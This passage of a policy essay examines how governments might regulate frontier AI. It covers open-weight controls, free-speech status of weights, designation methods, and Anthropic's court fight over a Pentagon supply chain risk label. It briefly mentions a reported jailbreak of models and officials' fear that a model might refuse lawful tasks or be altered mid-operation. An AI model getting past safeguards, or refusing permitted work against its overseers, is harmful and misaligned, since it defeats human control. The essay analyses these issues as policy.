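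The encryption precedent supports the view that export law cannot contain a freely available file. It is weaker evidence on whether governments can prevent such a file from being created. A skilled programmer could write an encryption program at home from published mathematics, whereas training a frontier model takes a data centre and a very large budget. A control on training or first release therefore has a better chance of working with AI than it had with encryption. Once the weights are public, controlling them looks much more like controlling encryption software.

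### Do restrictions drive people to unmonitored machines?

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative moves their use to places where nobody can see it. People might obtain models through informal channels or turn to providers in countries with laxer rules. If many did so, the restriction could leave the danger as large as before and the authorities knowing less about it.

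The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that buyers will evade controls on valuable goods, but the chips were H100s and H200s, which are made for data centres, and the buyers were not hobbyists. Gomes also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Those employees had escaped their employers' supervision, but the companies that run public chatbots can keep logs, so their use could still be monitored.

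Some people choose local models to escape restrictions. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models themselves. Members wanted privacy, reliable offline access and freedom from safety filters, which one member compared to "a dull knife that can't cut". But they also complained that open models were generally less capable, and many still used closed models for demanding work. These members are enthusiasts who have already set up local models, so ordinary users are probably less willing to switch to them.

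Where people go also depends on which model they want. If American clouds had to refuse Kimi K3, the cloud renter could not run it at home instead, because it is too large. They would have to use a foreign cloud or accept a smaller model. Users of large models would probably move from American hosts to foreign ones rather than to private machines, and American officials would still lose visibility.

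Whether this displacement outweighs the benefit of an identity check depends partly on how much weaker the models at home are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers use a closed service that catches 60% of them, so 400 go undetected. A strict identity check then drives 300 of the 1,000 to models at home, where nobody catches them. Of the 700 who remain, 280 go undetected, which brings the total to 580. If weaker models make each attacker at home half as dangerous as before, those 580 are as dangerous as 430 attackers on the closed service, slightly worse than the 400 without the check. If each is only a quarter as dangerous, the equivalent is 355, and the check has helped.

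The argument therefore depends on how much less capable home models are than closed ones, and on how many attackers the provider was catching. If it was catching few, little is lost by pushing attackers to home models. Gomes's warning is most convincing for tasks that home models already do nearly as well, such as writing fraudulent emails, and least convincing for long attacks on company networks.

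### What remains untested

The events of June 2026 could provide better evidence. Hosts could publish daily downloads of models small enough to run at home before, during and after Fable 5's withdrawal, along with usage figures for rival closed services. A rise in downloads that began on 12 June and faded in July would suggest that people switched to local models only temporarily. If they kept using local models after Fable 5 returned, the effect would be more serious. Researchers would have to allow for new models released in the same weeks, and they couldn't tell from download counts alone who was using a file or why.

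A similar study could measure what removing a model achieves. When a large host next deletes a popular model, researchers could count the copies that reappear elsewhere, time how long a newcomer takes to find a working one, and check whether it contains malicious software. They could also test whether fingerprints survive the rounding and fine-tuning that home users often do. If most newcomers gave up after an hour, removal would be more effective than the leftover copies suggest.

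The legal uncertainty is easier to resolve because it comes from wording that officials and legislators control. The Commission could say when a hobbyist's upload counts as commercial, and Commerce could say whether an earlier letter still applies to a model once it is published. Congress could remove the word "possess" from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, or limit it to people who hold a model to commit a crime. The laptop user and the private fine-tuner would then have no duty under any of the laws or bills compared here, regardless of the supply of new models.

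## Naming firms, setting criteria or sending private letters

A rule that spares people with home computers still has to identify the companies it covers. Legislators can name those companies in a statute, tell an agency to designate them under published criteria, or set a size test that few companies meet. Officials can also send a private order to a single company, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. The choice of method affects how fast a government can act, how well companies can predict their duties, and how easily officials can punish a company they dislike.

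| Method | Example | Who decides | Time before duties apply | How a company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming in a statute | The 2024 law on TikTok | Congress and the president | 270 days | Challenge the law's constitutionality |
| Designation | The EU's digital "gatekeepers" | The European Commission | 45 working days for the decision, then six months | Argue before the decision, then go to the EU's courts |
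| Size test | California's SB 53 | Each company applies the test to itself | About three months | Dispute the figures if the state sues |
| Private order | The June letter to Anthropic | The Commerce Department | Ninety minutes | Limited, and dependent on the law used |

### Designation under published criteria

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mostly of the heads of financial regulators, and let it designate companies whose failure could threaten the financial system for supervision by the Federal Reserve. These companies became known as systemically important financial institutions. Large banks came under stricter supervision automatically because of their size, so the council only had to decide which other businesses, such as insurers, to designate.

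The council studied a company's size, its debts and its links to other firms, using regulators' data and the company's own submissions. Designation required a two-thirds vote that included the Treasury secretary. The company received a written explanation, could ask for a hearing, and had 30 days after the final decision to sue.

The council designated four companies, and the insurer MetLife sued. In 2016 a federal judge cancelled MetLife's designation because the council had departed from its own guidance. It hadn't assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, and it had ignored the cost of designation to the company. The council later released the other three, the last in 2018. Publishing criteria allowed the court to check the council's decision, but it also helped a rich company escape designation. An AI regulator that had to show how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe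 might often lose in court, because researchers disagree about how to test for that risk.

The EU's Digital Markets Act makes designation easier by setting numerical thresholds. The Commission presumes that a company that meets them is a gatekeeper, meaning a platform that other businesses can hardly avoid. The company must have had at least €7.5 billion in European turnover in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion. Its service must also have 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a company below the thresholds after an investigation.

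The Commission named its first six gatekeepers in September 2023. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, challenged its designation on the grounds that its market value came mostly from China, but the EU's General Court rejected the challenge in July 2024. Apple had more success with iMessage, which met the thresholds but which the Commission decided not to designate after an investigation.

A similar method could cover the hypothetical start-up with the dangerous biology model, which falls below every size threshold, because an agency could designate it based on test results. The drawback is that this gives officials more discretion. A pure size threshold leaves them little room for favouritism, since a company can calculate for itself whether the law applies.

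Executive Order 14409 also relies on designation, but its standard is classified and the order sets out no appeal process. A developer could not show a court, as MetLife did, that the agency had ignored its own published guidance.

### When a statute names a company

Naming companies is simple, but the list soon goes out of date. If a legislature had passed a law in June 2023 that named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, it would have missed xAI, which Elon Musk announced the following month.

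The US Constitution also forbids Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular party without a trial. A court first asks whether the law singles out a party, by name or by a description that only that party could fit, and then whether it punishes that party. Naming someone is not enough to make a law a bill of attainder. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that put former President Nixon's papers in government custody, calling Nixon "a legitimate class of one".

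Courts use three tests to decide whether a law imposes punishment. They compare the law's burden with historical punishments, such as imprisonment, confiscation and bans on working in a profession. They ask whether the burden reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and they search the legislative record for evidence that lawmakers intended to punish. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom members of Congress considered subversive.

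The TikTok statute is the closest modern test of naming firms in a law. In April 2024, Congress named ByteDance and TikTok and required ByteDance to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. Under the same law, the president must give public notice and report to Congress before designating other foreign-controlled apps. TikTok argued that Congress had punished it by name.

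The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument in December 2024. A forced sale differs from confiscation because the owner is paid, and the judges saw the law as a way to prevent future harm from Chinese control of the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only free speech, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling on attainder still stands. Naming a company did not guarantee enforcement, since President Trump repeatedly ordered delays during 2025.

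Other cases suggest where the limit lies. The D.C. Circuit had already upheld a law that banned federal agencies from using software from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, and another that restricted the business of the Bell telephone companies, which it named. But in 2002 another appeals court struck down a New York law that stopped one electricity company, Con Edison, from charging customers for a nuclear plant's shutdown. The judges concluded that legislators had meant to punish the company.

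Congress could therefore probably name OpenAI and Anthropic in a law that required safety reports, or name Chinese developers in a law that kept their models out of federal contracts. But a law that closed Anthropic because its chief executive had criticised the government would very likely fail. A size test is safer than a list of names because any company can grow into the covered group or shrink out of it. Courts have generally applied the attainder clause only to legislatures, so it offers little protection against a letter from a cabinet secretary.

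### Are weights speech?

Even a law confined to a few firms could face a free-speech challenge if it stopped them from publishing weights. The nearest precedents are challenges to the encryption controls of the 1990s, the main ones brought by individuals. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a graduate student and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers read and write. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the code was speech. It found the export licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants no adequate route to a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the full court never ruled.

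Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code deserves protection because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in 2001 a third court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but the law was aimed at what the program did.

Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against sharing dangerous weights would target the abilities the weights provide, and that courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code.

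Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, treating a language model as "pure speech" because developers build it from human expression. A court that agreed would require the government to show that it had a compelling reason for its rule and had drawn the rule narrowly. The essay concedes that its claim is contestable and that AI systems could still be regulated.

The argument about function is stronger when a rule depends on something measurable, such as whether a model can build a working cyberattack. The argument would not help officials who blocked a model because they disliked its answers about politics. No court appears to have decided whether a model's weights are speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

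Vagle proposed in October 2026 that any scheme for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unsettled whether they are required. This is sensible, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole scheme years after companies had begun to rely on it.

The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to approve a film within a short, fixed time or go to court to stop it. The censor had to prove its case, and the court had to decide promptly. Under a similar rule for AI, an agency might have ten days to ask a judge to block an open-weight release, and the developer could publish if the agency missed the deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to sue instead. A law that covered only closed models would mostly avoid the problem, because their developers don't want to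 publish the weights.

### Notice and a chance to reply

Companies also have a right to due process, which usually means the government must give notice and hear objections before it takes away something the law protects. The D.C. Circuit applied this in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The label damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for some contracts. Officials must notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before applying such a label, unless they can show a particular need for urgency.

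A private export order fits poorly with this procedure. The Commerce Department could have argued in June that the danger from Fable 5 was too urgent for advance notice, and a court might have agreed. But Anthropic would have struggled to get ordinary court review, because the export control statute exempts the department from the general law that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency actions. A company mostly has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers.

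### The "supply chain risk" dispute

Anthropic's conflict with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, began before the June directive. The fullest public record of it is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

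The department later asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

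Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write advertisements for civilian planes.

On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two procurement laws. Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review decisions under one of those laws.

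| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, after the decision |
| Result | Designation set aside on 27 August | Designation upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |

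The government's security case began with a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He feared Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked those questions to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

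Part of this case failed in court in California. Anthropic showed that it cannot alter, monitor or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that the department could not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Rita Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its criticism.

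Their other actions supported this conclusion, because officials who really expected sabotage would have been unlikely to seek more software from Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April the White House was discussing how the government might use Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit found a stronger form of the security argument. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department will eventually need new versions. A military planner could reasonably worry that Claude might refuse only in an unusual situation that no test covered. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad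 motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that courts may review national security claims and that companies may criticise officials. But he thinks the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

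Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, agrees in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes the law a possible means of coercion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

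The two rulings apply laws that define a supply chain risk differently, so they conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagreed more sharply about motive. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal of a contract term. Judge Lin was also examining the broader bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced online, where the language was most openly hostile.

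The security argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a poor one for stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude or forbidding a contractor's unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easier.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). An engineer at a defence contractor might lose access to Claude for military projects but could still use it at home.

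Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

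### Was Anthropic singled out again in June?

The June export directive named only Anthropic's models and came while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Just Security noted that this led some people to suspect deliberate targeting. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same things as Fable 5 strengthens the suspicion, since Commerce did not restrict GPT-5.5.

Other facts suggest that officials had a real security concern. They also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so they were worried about more than one company. Commerce lifted its controls within three weeks, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic.

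The evidence of retaliation is much stronger for February than for June. Judge Lin had emails, public statements and an official memo to examine, whereas no court has ruled on the motives for the export directive. It would be most useful to know whether Commerce ran the reported jailbreak on GPT-5.5 before acting, and what it found. If the same method worked equally well on both models, officials would have to explain why they restricted only one.

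### Speed, secrecy and favouritism

Private orders have advantages in an emergency. If officials learned that a model could help attackers shut down hospitals, they could not wait 45 working days for a designation. Attackers might also learn from a public order which weakness to look for.

But officials can keep a technical flaw secret while publishing the order, its legal basis and the steps the company must take. Courts can also sometimes decide a security case on public evidence, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld the TikTok law without considering the classified material the government had filed. Just Security points out that Commerce's private letters about chip sales have often preceded public rules. A letter could therefore work as a stopgap if a public rule soon replaced it.

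Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to plan. A developer that knows the standard can add safeguards before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. If it doesn't know the standard, it may decide the safest course is to stay on good terms with officials, even if that means keeping quiet about policies it opposes.

Officials could also show favouritism when they help choose early users. Juan Londoño, the Cato Institute analyst, warned that this part of the June order could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. In one, officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but refuse the Democrats. In the other, a president blocks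 one company's model but approves one from a rival in which his family has invested. Outsiders could not easily detect such decisions while the list of partners stays secret.

The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review for any temporary restriction on a model, and suggests a possible congressional override. These safeguards would apply to both open-weight and closed models, whichever law officials used. The government has already used both procurement law and export law against Anthropic, so if Congress limited only one of them, officials could turn to the other.

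Disclosure would probably deter favouritism most, because competitors and journalists could compare how officials treated similar models. Court review would give the company a remedy, but judges often defer to the government on security. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it weighed military needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

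An override would be hard to use because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a measure and send it to the president, who could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress could avoid this by making each restriction expire after, say, 45 days unless a judge extended it. The government would then have to justify keeping a model off the market, and a company would not need enough allies in Congress to lift the restriction.

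### What a ruling or a published framework would settle

If the full D.C. Circuit rehears Anthropic's case and adopts Judge Henderson's reading, officials will need evidence of deliberate subversion to exclude a supplier under the 2018 law. If the September ruling stands, an AI company that limits how the government may use its model could be given the same label as a saboteur. Neither result would decide whether Commerce can treat online access to a model as an export. Courts probably won't decide whether model weights are speech until the government stops someone from publishing them.

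If the government published the August framework, companies could see which models it covers, how officials choose trusted partners and what happens to a developer that declines to take part. Smaller developers could prepare for the process before they had a model powerful enough to qualify.

Publication would not show whether officials apply the framework fairly, because the test that decides which models are covered would remain classified. Congress could direct an inspector general with access to the test results to compare models from different companies and report whether those with similar scores were treated alike. That would reveal favouritism without telling attackers what each model can do.
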